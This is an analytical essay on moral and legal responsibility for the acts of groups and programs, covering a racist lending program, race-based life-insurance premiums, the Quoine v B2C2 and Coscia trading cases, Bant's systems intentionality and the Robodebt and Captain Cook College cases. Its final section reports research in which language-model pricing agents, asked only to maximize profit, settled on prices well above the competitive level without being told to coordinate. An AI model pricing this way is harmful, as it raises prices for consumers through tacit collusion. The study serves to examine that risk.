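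The version spread over six months is better for that purpose because ignorance can then be a real excuse. The procedural intention remains, but it does not make someone who voted on an insurer's question in January responsible for a purchase in June that they could not have foreseen. *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* finds that a group can do wrong with no member responsible only when people are cooperating and someone has a justified false belief or expectation. Suppose B and C believed that the device worked, but it turns out to be useless. They are at fault for the wasted money if they didn't read the test results. If they checked as carefully as anyone could, they are not at fault, but then it is hard to see what the company should have done differently, except perhaps listen to A.

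## A lending program that outlasts its programmer's prejudice

A racist programmer writes a program that rejects mortgage applicants because of their race. Years later the programmer sees that racism is wrong and gives it up, but the program keeps running unchanged. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, compare this program with a group, such as a company, that acts in racist ways. If all its members gave up their racism, they say, the group would stop, because the members would also begin to remove its racist policies and traditions.

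Some writers had argued that if companies can be responsible for what they do, robots can be too. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, for example, thought it unreasonable for criminal law to apply to companies but not to AI systems, because AI systems imitate human attributes much better. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that a company needs people every time it acts, while a finished program no longer needs its programmer as a "puppeteer".

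Velasquez had argued since 1983 that a company's acts originate in the members who plan and carry them out, but he does not trace a program's acts to its programmer in the same way. He used to worry that blaming companies would let guilty members escape. He and Bhargava see no similar worry about AI, because no human being carries out the refusal of a loan. The programmer may have to answer for writing the program, but they treat that as a separate matter.

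That separation seems too sharp. Someone who poisons a well in March and repents in April has still killed whoever drinks from it in May. The refusals also seem to originate in the programmer by Velasquez's own test, since the programmer planned to deny loans to Black applicants, say, and wrote the rule that refuses them. The programmer didn't know who would apply, and so never intended to refuse Mrs. Jones in particular, but did specifically intend to refuse people like her. Bhargava and Velasquez could answer that a well makes no decisions. But the comparison is fair if the program decides by applying the programmer's rule, and less fair if it derives its own rule from thousands of past loans.

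In that case the programmer's old intention might match the result without having caused it. Bhargava and Velasquez give an example of this, although they use it against defenders of corporate responsibility. A Mafia boss intends to kill a rival at a wedding. Before he can, the toddler in his arms fires a gun, thinking it is a toy, and kills the rival. The boss wanted this result, but he did not murder anyone. Likewise, if the program would have learned to refuse Black applicants no matter who wrote it, the programmer's racism does not explain the refusals.

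List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a more general test. A mental state is the "difference-making cause" of an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would also have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. List's intention to vote yes in a committee passes because he raises his arm when he has the intention and not otherwise. If we extend the test to the lending program, the programmer's past prejudice passes, provided it produced the rule, but the programmer's present opinions fail because the program refuses the same people whatever the programmer now thinks. Bhargava and Velasquez believe that in a company the members' present opinions would pass.

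### The company's excuse

They also think this control by members gives companies an excuse. They grant, for the sake of argument, that companies have beliefs, desires and intentions, and consider a bad corporate act for which the people who carried it out are to blame. They say the company could not have acted otherwise, because it can act only through those people, who also supplied its beliefs and aims. They compare it to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that the person can't help committing a crime. We would excuse that person, so they conclude that we should excuse the company, both here and in nearly every similar case.

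They argue that a program does not have this excuse, because it does not rely on its programmer to act. They leave open whether programs are responsible for anything, and say only that theories of corporate responsibility, which face this extra difficulty, can't help to settle the question.

The neuroscientist is an odd choice for this purpose, because after the operation the victim will commit the crime without any further help. The lending program can likewise run without its programmer, but a company needs its members to keep working.

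Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, uses nearly the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. On his view, designing a machine is like covertly manipulating a person, because the designer settles both the machine's goals and how it will choose, so machines are always excused from responsibility. Companies have designers too, but they also have members whose convictions do not come from the design. A board can adopt an environmental policy because its directors care about the environment. Users can also revise a machine, but Courtenage regards them as outside it, so their free will does not become part of the machine's. Even a machine that rewrote its own code would be following standards that its first designer gave it. He concedes that a very loose design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible, but he doesn't say how loose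 it must be.

Both arguments leave out part of what makes manipulation an excuse. The operation overrode wishes that the neuroscientist's victim already had. A new program has no earlier wishes to override, and neither does a new company. Hess deals with this better in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* (2014), which answers the charge that companies are puppets. She says that imposing a belief on a company in violation of its existing commitments would be like brainwashing or hypnosis, but that a company acts freely when it acts on its own commitments. On this view, manipulation sometimes excuses companies but usually doesn't. Hess assumes that a company can have commitments of its own, but Bhargava and Velasquez grant this for the sake of argument.

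### Premiums from another era

American life insurance is a real case of company rules outlasting the thinking behind them. From the 1880s, some insurers charged Black customers more than white customers. Heen (2009), in *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates*, describes how they turned a racial hierarchy into categories of actuarial risk. Metropolitan Life dropped explicit race-based rates for some new policies in 1948, and by the early 1960s the industry's professional bodies had approved mortality tables that did not separate the races. Most of these changes came without a court order. Heen argues that the people who made them acted on a new understanding of race, although civil rights campaigners and changes in the market also pushed them.

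So far this is what Bhargava and Velasquez would predict. But the reforms mostly covered new policies. In a 1988 survey, 22 insurers reported that they were still collecting race-based premiums on old ones.

American General acquired about 4.9 million policies that charged Black customers more when it bought several smaller insurers. The company said it had acquired the policies unknowingly. According to Insurance Journal (2000), investigators found evidence that it kept collecting the higher premiums until Florida's insurance commissioner ordered it to stop in April 2000. Heen cites a report that some Black policyholders paid up to a third more than white ones.

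Monumental Life had taken on about 5 million policies from more than 240 companies. ThinkAdvisor's *Monumental to Address Possible Race-Based Rates* (2003) quotes the company's statement that it had never itself issued policies with race-based premiums. The D.C. Department of Insurance and Securities Regulation's *Multi-State Examination of Monumental Life Insurance Company* (2003) likewise attributes the pricing to companies that Monumental later acquired or bought business from.

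A clerk at one of these insurers in 1995 might send a Black customer a bill for the amount in the contract, intending to collect what is due. The bill charges the customer extra for being Black, but the clerk may not know this, and in that case does not intend it under that description. Whoever did intend it may have worked for another firm and died long ago. The company acts through a person here, as Bhargava and Velasquez say it must, but the clerk's opinion of racism makes no difference to the bill, because someone can reject racism without knowing what is in contracts that came from another company.

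Bhargava and Velasquez could reply that people can open the cabinet. Monumental said that it discovered the problem itself and brought it to the regulators, which a program would not have done unless someone had designed it to look for such things. The 22 companies were not wholly ignorant either, because somebody at each of them knew enough to answer the survey. These people may have thought that a signed contract settled the matter, or they may have wanted the money. Either way, they resemble the chess programmer who hears about the early queen moves and releases the next version without fixing them. The insurers' members could control them, but a change of heart would not change the premiums until someone also found the rule and repealed it.

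Members who know about a rule may still follow it if each thinks the others want it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that a group's intention can survive even after every member has privately dropped it. In Gilbert (2009), *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill, but on the way up each secretly decides to go only halfway. When a passer-by asks how far they intend to go, Olive says their intention is to reach the top. Gilbert thinks this is true, because neither of them can cancel a shared intention without the other's agreement. *Intuitions about joint commitment* reports Bratman's reply that once Ned has changed his mind, the two no longer share the intention.

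Suppose all the managers of a lender are privately ashamed of a racist policy, but nobody dares to bring it up. On Gilbert's theory, they may still share an intention that none of them has individually, which is more than most reductionists would accept. On Bratman's theory, only a habit of following the policy is left. Either way, Black applicants still won't get loans, so all the managers can reform without the company reforming. Gilbert's theory explains less about the insurers, because it requires a joint commitment, and the clerk in 1995 never made one with the people who set the premiums.

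### The people who keep the program running

Bhargava and Velasquez say that human beings do not operate AI agents "in any meaningful sense". The lending program no longer needs its programmer, but a bank still has to send it applications and act on its answers, and people at the bank can compare approval rates, change the program or switch it off. List discusses the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that we should see such machines as collaborating with the people who initiate, supervise and manage what they do. List answers that a system could still make its own choices while running. That may be so, but it doesn't relieve the supervisors of any responsibility.

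People who work alongside a program sometimes notice that it discriminates. A staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to save work in screening applicants, and the school hoped it would also remove inconsistencies in how staff selected them. Neither stated purpose was to exclude anyone because of race or sex. In December 1986, two senior lecturers reported that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names, according to a 1988 editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database. After that report, anyone who chose to keep using the program would have been knowingly tolerating the discrimination.

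The lending program, like the shop's program that orders stock at night, challenges the claim that companies act only through people, because the bank can refuse a loan at midnight with nobody at work. Even if every employee, including the programmer, gave up their prejudice, the bank would go on refusing Black applicants until somebody checked the program. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) contrasts AI systems with companies, arguing that a company's decisions can "ultimately" be traced to human agents and shareholders. But if we can trace the midnight refusal to people just because they decided to use the program, we can trace the program's output to them too.

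The claim that AI systems are not made up of agents is also out of date. Bhargava and Velasquez give a motherboard and a computer chip as examples of an AI system's parts. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) already suggested that "AI swarms", or aggregates of AI systems, might be a separate kind of actor. Developers now build pipelines in which several AI agents pass work to one another. A bank could have one agent summarize each application, a second estimate the risk and a third write the decision. Bhargava and Velasquez define an AI agent loosely, as a human-made device that perceives its environment and makes its own decisions with some degree of intelligence. By that definition, all three are agents, and the pipeline acts through them.

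The pipeline doesn't necessarily have a company's excuse, because that excuse depended on members who were themselves to blame, and Bhargava and Velasquez leave open whether an AI agent can be to blame. They could therefore limit their premise to human members and keep most of the argument. The story of one programmer's conversion is harder to keep. Deleting any racist rule from the second agent's instructions may change little if the first agent still notes which neighborhood an applicant lives in, and different developers may have written the two sets of instructions.

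### An intention in the past tense

A shopping list with "milk" on it is still about milk after its writer gives up dairy, because a later change of mind does not erase derived intentionality. A reductionist can therefore say that the racism in the lending program and in the old premiums came entirely from people, even if no designer or operator shares it today. But then the design claim, that a structure's aims are its designers' aims, is true only of aims the designers once had. In 1999, there might have been nobody who still intended a policyholder to pay more, although somebody once had.

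Nothing in the lending program changed on the day its programmer gave up racism. If the program's structure has an intention of its own today, it had one from the start, alongside the programmer's. We would need some reason to think so besides the fact that the program kept running after nobody held the intention. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that companies and AI systems are alike in being goal-directed agents that are not human. He is more cautious about simple programs, and thinks we should not attribute free will to a chess computer, because we can explain its moves just as well without treating it as making choices. The same seems true of a program that applies a rule somebody typed into it.

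The programmer's own position did change that day. If the reformed programmer remembers the rule and knows the bank still uses the program but tells no one, the programmer is letting the refusals continue and can no longer claim to believe they are right.

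## Trading programs in court: whose state of mind judges looked for

A program can act years after its programmer finished writing it. A court that wants to know what someone intended by the result has to decide whose intention to examine, and at what date. Judges in Singapore and Chicago have faced this question about trading software. In Australia, some judges have instead looked for a company's intention in the way it runs its business, without first identifying an individual who had that intention.

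### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine, a Singapore company, ran a cryptocurrency exchange. It was also the exchange's main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. Its software set these offers by looking up prices on other exchanges.

B2C2, an English firm, made markets there too. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written nearly all of its software. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how the software took the twenty best orders on the exchange, ignored any that were too small, and calculated a price from the rest. It then adjusted that price in further steps before placing its own order. Without usable orders, the process would have stopped, so Boonen gave the software a fallback price. For sales of ether, he first chose a very high number of bitcoin per ether, then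 lowered it to 50, and finally to 10.

On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to its market-making program. The program could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing orders, so over the next six days the exchange ran short of orders. Two customers, the firm Pulsar and the trader Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software continually calculated the cost of buying that ether back at the prices on offer. Once few sellers remained, this cost rose so much that the software treated the loans as unsafe and automatically bought ether on the customers' behalf at the best price available.

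By then the best price was B2C2's fallback. B2C2 sold ether at 10 bitcoin each or a tiny fraction less, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In thirteen trades it sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Boonen intended the software to ask for 10 bitcoin when it found no usable orders. That doesn't mean he intended it to sell ether to Pulsar at 250 times the market rate, although that was the result on April 19. Deep Blue's programmers left most moves to a calculation, but Boonen chose this number himself. He was more like a programmer who stores a reply in a chess program's opening book for a position that will probably never come up.

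### Why the majority looked to the programmer

Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, one party's mistake about a term of a contract makes the contract void if the other party actually knew of the mistake. The courts can also set a contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules, if the other party should have known of the mistake, provided it behaved unconscionably. So the judges had to establish what B2C2 knew or should have known.

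Quoine wanted the court to imagine the parties meeting on the floor of the exchange that day, where presumably nobody would have agreed to pay 10 bitcoin. The trial judge called this "wholly artificial", since the parties had chosen to trade without meeting. He thought that the relevant intention behind what a kitchen blender does is that of the person who put in the ingredients and started it. For trading software, he thought it was that of the person who caused it to work as it did, whom he took to be the programmer.

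Four of the five appeal judges agreed, mainly because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. It could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do, so the judges could work back from its output to his state of mind.

They considered a longer period than the trial judge, who had asked what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant part of the program. They counted knowledge up to the moment of the contract, including that of whoever was running the program. Otherwise a firm could discover that its software was profiting from other people's errors, leave it on, and plead that the programmer had never foreseen this.

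This rule would not help a programmer who wrote a program for a bad purpose and later regretted it, like the reformed author of the racist lending program. The majority thought that if the programmer designed the software to exploit mistakes, it made no difference that the mistake happened later. New knowledge can make a programmer's position worse, but regret does not seem to improve it while the program is still running.

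The majority asked whether Boonen had set the price knowing, or when he should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. Critics of the trial judge had objected that no programmer can know about a mistake nobody has made yet, but the majority replied that programmers don't have to predict the future. Boonen could have aimed to take advantage of someone's mistake without having heard of Pulsar, just as the racist programmer could aim to refuse people like Mrs. Jones without having heard of her.

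The evidence was that Boonen had no such aim. He wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He knew that the fallback price might reach the exchange, but thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered customers who traded with borrowed money. The trial judge found his choice opportunistic but not sinister. When Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he sent Quoine an urgent email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought that someone who had anticipated the mistake and designed software to exploit it would not have behaved this way. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

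The majority needed much less to find that a contract existed. Neither side knew that the trades would happen or at what price, but both had chosen to let algorithms make contracts for them. The judges compared an English case in which insurers were bound by policies that software had issued without their knowledge. The judge in that case had compared the software to a parking garage's ticket machine. In the terms used for the coin toss, a procedural intention was enough to bind people to a sale that none of them had specifically intended. Undoing the sale would have required showing that B2C2 knew or should have known that the buyers were mistaken about this kind of sale in particular.

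The judges also treated buyer and seller differently. For the seller, B2C2, they asked about the person who wrote its software, but for the buyer, Pulsar, they relied on the beliefs of a co-founder who had not written the software that placed its orders, which Quoine had supplied. Lord Mance, the only dissenting judge, found it odd that the trial had paid so much attention to the customers' state of mind and so little to Quoine's. If the programmer's state of mind is the one that matters, the relevant mistaken belief on the buying side would seem to be Quoine's.

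### Lord Mance's dissent

Mance thought the majority's test was almost impossible to meet. Quoine had to show either that Boonen foresaw these particular trades or that he believed any sale at 10 bitcoin would result from a mistake. Boonen could answer that an extraordinary market event might one day make 10 bitcoin a sensible price, although no such event had ever occurred.

When people make contracts in person, a court considers what each of them knew about the market at the time. If a seller quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, a buyer who knows the trade will see the error at once. B2C2 had no one present who could notice such an error, and Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", did not think B2C2 should profit from that.

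Mance would have allowed a court to cancel the trades if every reasonable trader who knew what was going on would have recognized a serious malfunction, so long as nobody else had acquired rights in the meantime. Boonen's email showed that he recognized a malfunction almost as soon as he looked. Mance also pointed out that such errors can happen without anyone being careless, for example if a mouse ate through the cable that linked the exchange to Quoine's market-making program.

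The majority answered that the parties had given up any chance to review a trade before it became final. They could have bargained for a right to review strange trades, and they hadn't. This seems a reasonable answer to B2C2 and Quoine, whose businesses ran on trading software, but less so to Pulsar, which had no control over when the exchange would buy on its behalf and no warning of the price.

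Mance's rule may well be fairer, but it would not establish who intended the trades. He accepted that B2C2 knew nothing of the mistake when it occurred. His test is what someone would have known if they had been watching, and a court can decide that without finding that anyone had a relevant thought at the time.

### The trader who asked for a decoy

Boonen wrote B2C2's software and helped to run the company, whereas Michael Coscia, an American commodities trader, paid someone else to write his trading program. Since 2010 it has been a crime in the United States to place an order on a commodities market "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", a practice known as spoofing. In 2015 a jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and fraud, and a judge later sentenced him to three years in prison. He appealed to the federal appeals court in Chicago.

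The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes one round of Coscia's trading in copper futures, which are contracts to buy or sell copper at a later date. Coscia wanted to sell five contracts at 32755 in the market's units, slightly above the going price. His software placed this small order and then large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The large orders made demand appear to be surging, and the five contracts sold. The software then offered 184 contracts for sale, which made copper look plentiful and allowed Coscia to buy five back at 32750. It canceled the large orders immediately. The whole round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia made $1.4 million this way over ten weeks.

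He argued that the large orders were real, since anyone could have traded against them while they were open, and some people did. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so a record of cancellations did not by itself distinguish him from honest competitors. The prosecution had to prove that he already intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them.

Jeremiah Park, who designed the software, supplied much of the proof. He testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and be used to "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react. He also explained that the software canceled a large order after a short time, usually measured in milliseconds, or once the small order had filled completely, or as soon as any part of the large order had filled.

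The last of these conditions is especially hard to explain innocently. Someone who really wants to buy a large amount of copper is glad when sellers start to respond, but Coscia's software withdrew its orders when they did. When regulators asked him about this, he said, "That's just how it was programmed." If Park was telling the truth, Coscia had asked him to program it that way.

Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017) reports that at the hearing Judge Kenneth Ripple singled out Park's testimony as critical. In the written opinion rejecting the appeal, Ripple presents it as part of a larger body of evidence, no single piece of which was necessarily enough. The other evidence included Coscia's fill rates on the Chicago exchange, where about 36% of his small orders were filled but only 0.08% of his large ones.

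Neither Boonen nor Coscia expected these orders to be filled. But Boonen was content for B2C2 to sell if someone accepted his price, and it did sell. Coscia wanted other traders to see his large orders but didn't want anyone to accept them. A court therefore can't tell what someone intended by an order just from how unlikely it was to be filled. It also needs to know what the person wanted to happen if the order was filled, which Park was in a good position to report.

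The Chicago case also suggests that "the programmer" is not quite the right answer to the question asked in Singapore. If Coscia had told Park that the cancellations were a safety feature, and Park had believed him, the code would have been the same, but only Coscia would have intended to deceive anyone. The trial judge in Singapore spoke of the person responsible for causing the software to work as it did, and added that this meant the programmer. Boonen fit both descriptions. When the two descriptions fit different people, the first seems to be the one that matters, and in Chicago it fit Coscia, the customer who had ordered the software.

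Coscia can't have formed a separate intention about each of the more than 450,000 large orders. He needed only one intention, that the software should place orders of this kind and cancel them. This intention was still specific in the relevant sense, because he wanted these cancellations and not merely for a procedure to be followed whatever the result. This is a very strong case for reductionism, because the software's purpose was Coscia's own.

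### Reading a company's intention from its systems

The Chicago judges thought the software's cancellation rules were strong evidence of intent. Elise Bant (2025), a law professor in Western Australia, proposes a theory she calls systems intentionality in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*. She holds that a company's systems of conduct, policies and practices "manifest" its state of mind in two senses. They reveal what the company intends, as Coscia's cancellation rules revealed what he intended. They also instantiate that intention, meaning that it consists in the systems, so there is no need to look for it in a director's mind.

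French's decision structure is an obvious precursor to this theory, and Bant cites French's 1984 book among earlier work on organizational blame. But French started from the organization chart and the official rules, which Danley objected that companies often ignore, while Bant looks at what a company regularly does. The fraud at National Semiconductor was a problem for French's account because the official procedure was to test the chips. On Bant's theory, if employees routinely faked the records, then faking them was the company's system, whatever the manual required.

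Bant wants to discourage companies from arranging their affairs so that nobody knows enough to be blamed. In *Rethinking Public Responsibility* she extends the theory to governments, using the example of Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government used to recover supposed debts from people on welfare. Government representatives first said the scheme's purpose was to protect the integrity of the welfare system. As evidence of harm emerged, they began to speak of administrative error. Ministers and senior officials pleaded mistakes and ignorance. Bant argues that the way the scheme worked shows that the Australian state itself had a culpable state of mind, beyond anything these people admitted to.

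In 2024 Australia's highest court had a chance to consider her theory. Captain Cook College offered online vocational courses. The government paid students' tuition fees directly to colleges under a loan program, according to a passage from the judgment reprinted in *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024). The summary of the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) explains that the college changed its enrollment process, removing safeguards that had reduced a known risk that people would enroll unknowingly or in unsuitable courses and still be enrolled when the fees fell due. Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct* puts the fees the college claimed for such students at about $54 million. The consumer regulator sued the college for unconscionable conduct and won.

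Seven judges heard the case. Justice Michelle Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Justice James Edelman preferred the phrase "systems liability" and said this approach makes it possible to prove a company's state of mind without evidence about responsible individuals. According to Bant, both used this reasoning to find that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally.

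It is less clear how much support they had. Bant says that Justices Simon Steward and Robert Beech-Jones "arguably" endorsed Gordon's analysis. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, says more definitely that they supported it. He describes Edelman's approach as related to Gordon's but developed separately. On a generous count, four of the seven judges favored some version of the approach, though they did not all write in the same terms. Neither Bant nor Cheong lists the other three, Chief Justice Stephen Gageler and Justices Jacqueline Gleeson and Jayne Jagot, as supporters.

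Two days after the ruling, Bant (2024) suggested in an email to other legal scholars, *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, that Gordon's and Edelman's reasoning could apply across civil and criminal law. Bant has since acknowledged that the court's endorsement was "partial and constrained", partly because the court could decide only the issues before it. Those issues concerned a consumer protection law, and how widely the reasoning applies will depend largely on later judges.

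American prosecutors have been moving the other way. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) describes speeches from December 2025 in which two senior Justice Department officials said prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they could also charge an individual whose conduct they could fairly attribute to it. One official specifically did not want companies to be liable for knowledge scattered around an organization. Officials can support this charging policy without any view about whether companies have minds, but it would rule out many of the cases for which Bant designed her theory.

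### Who adopts a system?

Bant describes organizations as adopting the systems through which they act, and a reductionist will want to know what adopting a system involves. Somebody at the college, or at its parent company, decided to change the enrollment process. The risks were known, so presumably some of the people involved knew about them. The regulator also pursued Blake Wills, the parent company's chief operating officer, who had been acting chief executive of the college for part of the period. Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* explains that someone can be liable for taking part in a company's unconscionable conduct if they know the essential facts, even if they don't realize the conduct is unconscionable.

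The systems approach was useful in this case because the court could reach a conclusion about the college without first working out exactly who had known what. But this advantage concerns proof. If managers removed the safeguards to enroll more students, and understood what kind of students these would be, their intentions account for the result and there is no further intention to attribute to the college itself.

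Bant's theory would go beyond this only if a company could adopt a system that nobody in it had chosen. Practices do sometimes arise this way. In the imaginary chip plant where the night shift's stamp confused a clerk, false records went out every month for three years and nobody knew. Bant might call this a system of conduct, but would then have to say what state of mind it manifests. It would be strange to say that the plant intended to deceive its customers. The plant was more plausibly reckless, since a company that rewards fast shipping and never checks its tests does not seem to care much whether they take place. But we would also call the managers reckless, or at least careless, for the same reasons.

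Bant's theory is more useful when several companies are involved. She argues that companies can operate together as one coordinated system, which usually manifests the parent company's state of mind. She allows that looser networks of independent firms may also form such a system. Hyundai, Transocean and BP had no common decision structure, so it was hard to say which of them was responsible for the Deepwater Horizon spill under Werhane's theory. Bant could look at how they coordinated their work in practice, but she would still need to show that this coordination expressed some attitude towards the danger, and whose attitude it was.

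### Programs that nobody can predict

The majority in Singapore limited their rule to deterministic programs. The trial judge had said that the law would have to develop as computers replaced human actions, particularly where a computer "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". He did not say whose knowledge would count in such cases.

Determinism may be the wrong test of what a programmer knew. The judges defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input, but they also described it as one that does just what its programmer told it to and can't develop its own responses. These are different properties. A program that tosses a virtual coin to choose between two prices is not deterministic, yet its programmer knows everything it can do. A large neural network that uses no random numbers can be fully deterministic, and its programmers may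 still have no idea what price it will quote. For finding out what a programmer knew, whether they could foresee the output matters much more than whether the same input would produce the same output again.

Suppose that Boonen had trained a program on past trades instead of typing in a fallback price, and that the program began quoting 10 bitcoin whenever it found no other orders. He would have chosen the data and set the program to seek profits, but no one would have chosen the price, so a court that asked whether he set it to exploit mistakes would have to answer no. B2C2 would then keep the bitcoin even more easily than in the real case, and firms would benefit from knowing less about their own software.

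The majority's rule partly protects against this. It covers what the person running the program learns before the contract, so a firm that notices strange prices and does nothing is at risk. In equity it also covers what the programmer should have known, and a careful programmer would probably test the software on an empty market. But the other side would still have to show that the firm had behaved unconscionably.

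Mance's test would work just as well for a program nobody can predict, because it does not depend on how the price was set. A reasonable trader would see that 250 times the market rate was absurd whether a person typed it in or a neural network produced it.

The law that Coscia broke is harder to apply. A trader might tell a learning program only to make money, and the program might discover that large orders followed by quick cancellations move prices in its favor and begin to trade much as Coscia's software did. Nobody could describe a request for a decoy, as Park did, because the trader never made one. At first nobody intends the cancellations. If the trader then reads the trading records, understands them and leaves the program running, the trader knows that it will cancel the orders. Knowing this may not amount to intending it, since Ferrero's electrician also knows that the light will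 come on and doesn't care. But the trader does care, because the cancellations make the money, and a jury might reasonably conclude that by then the trader meant them to continue.

Bant's approach is in some ways the best suited to unpredictable programs. The college's enrollment process was unpredictable too, since no one could say in advance which students would turn out to be unsuitable, only that some would. Judges could still infer an intention from the process as a whole, and they could do the same with a program that a company keeps using after its pattern of behavior has become obvious. A single strange output, such as one odd trade, would be harder to treat this way because it is not a system.

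We can read too much into such patterns. According to Sparke Helmore's summary of the Australian case, if a company's system creates a foreseeable risk and the harm then happens, it doesn't matter whether the company intended that particular risk to come about. This may be a sensible rule about liability for unconscionable conduct, but it doesn't describe intention. A hospital that performs thousands of operations can foresee that some will go wrong, but it doesn't intend any of them to.

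### What a court finds and what it attributes

Gervais and Nay argued that courts have always inferred or imputed intent for their own purposes. Coscia's case only partly fits this claim, because the jury had to decide what Coscia had meant to do and could have been wrong. In Singapore, the judges made a factual finding about Boonen's state of mind, then applied a legal rule that treated it as B2C2's. They could have chosen a different rule without learning anything new about Boonen or B2C2.

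The Australian judges' statements about the college are harder to classify. The legal magazine LSJ describes corporate consciousness as "an increasingly ubiquitous legal fiction", and says that a court can attribute intentions to a company directly from its systems "in an appropriate case". Velasquez could agree with all of this and call it a prescriptive ascription, like a child's announcement that a toy soldier has an enemy. Bant observes that lawyers commonly treat a company's state of mind as a fact, like a person's, but she also describes finding it as an exercise in interpretation. An interpretation can be true to the evidence or not, so her view is not simply that courts invent a company's state of mind. But a lawyer interpreting a contract looks for what its words would mean to a reasonable reader, which can differ from what anyone who signed it had in mind.

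The college would owe the same penalty on either view, so a judge can decide the case correctly, and write that corporations think through systems, without settling whether French or Velasquez was right.

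## Pricing agents that charge high prices without being told to

Michael Coscia's programmer could testify that Coscia had asked for a decoy, but someone who asks software only for profit leaves no such evidence. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, set prices for simulated firms. The researchers told the models to seek profit and did not mention coordinating with anyone, but prices settled well above the competitive level. They ran the first experiments in the winter of 2023–24 and have since extended them to newer models, most recently in a version of the paper dated August 2026.

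### Two sellers, 300 rounds

In the main experiment, two firms sell similar but not identical products, and each leaves its pricing to a separate agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Both agents set a price at the same time in each of 300 rounds. A unit costs 1 to produce. If a firm charges *p* and its rival charges *r*, the firm sells this many units:

100 × e^((2 − p)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − r)/0.25) + 1]

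The final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither firm. A firm that cuts its price wins some of these customers and some of its rival's, but never all of them.

A single owner of both firms would charge the monopoly price of 1.92 for each product, and each firm would earn 33.75 a round. With separate owners, each firm has an incentive to undercut the other. If one drops to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92, it earns about 41 that round and its rival about 20. The competitive price is 1.47. If both firms charge it, each earns 22.29 a round and neither can gain by changing its price alone, which is true of no other pair of prices.

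The agents did not have the formula. Each received its own cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and a record of the last 100 rounds with both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. It also received the notes on its plans and insights that it had written in the previous round, because the model otherwise retains nothing between rounds. The agents could not exchange messages and were not told that the competitor was software.

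Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the agent's prompt, its written instructions. In both, they told the agent that its top priority was to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run" and that it should explore many pricing strategies. In P1, they added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In P2, they instead allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

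The researchers ran each version 21 times and averaged the last 50 rounds. Under P2 the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price and the monopoly price. P1 led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. In some P1 runs, prices went above 1.92.

### What one sentence changed

When Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether undercutting a competitor usually means selling more, the answer was yes in all 20 trials with each prompt, so P2's remark about lower prices gave the model no new information. But the wording did change what the agents wrote in their plans. P2 agents wrote more about undercutting and experimenting, while P1 agents wrote more about keeping prices where they were and avoiding price wars.

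To test whether such plans affect prices, the researchers went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The plans therefore affect prices, but 0.039 is less than a tenth of the difference between the competitive and monopoly prices, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war, so something else must explain most of the agents' high prices.

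The agents also tended to follow each other's prices up and down, which could be a way of rewarding high prices and punishing cuts. If so, the punishment was mild. Under P1, when the rival's price was 0.10 lower in one round, an agent's price was only about 0.01 lower in the next. A firm could have profited by undercutting a rival that responded so weakly, although a large cut might have provoked a stronger response. Some of the high prices may simply come from agents that had not found a more profitable price.

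The effect of a phrase is hard to predict. Fish and colleagues changed P2 to say that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. In theory, this should make undercutting more attractive, because the gain comes before any price war. But the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often than before.

### Newer models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. *EconEvals* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers and two others, had already found this tendency in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to varying degrees.

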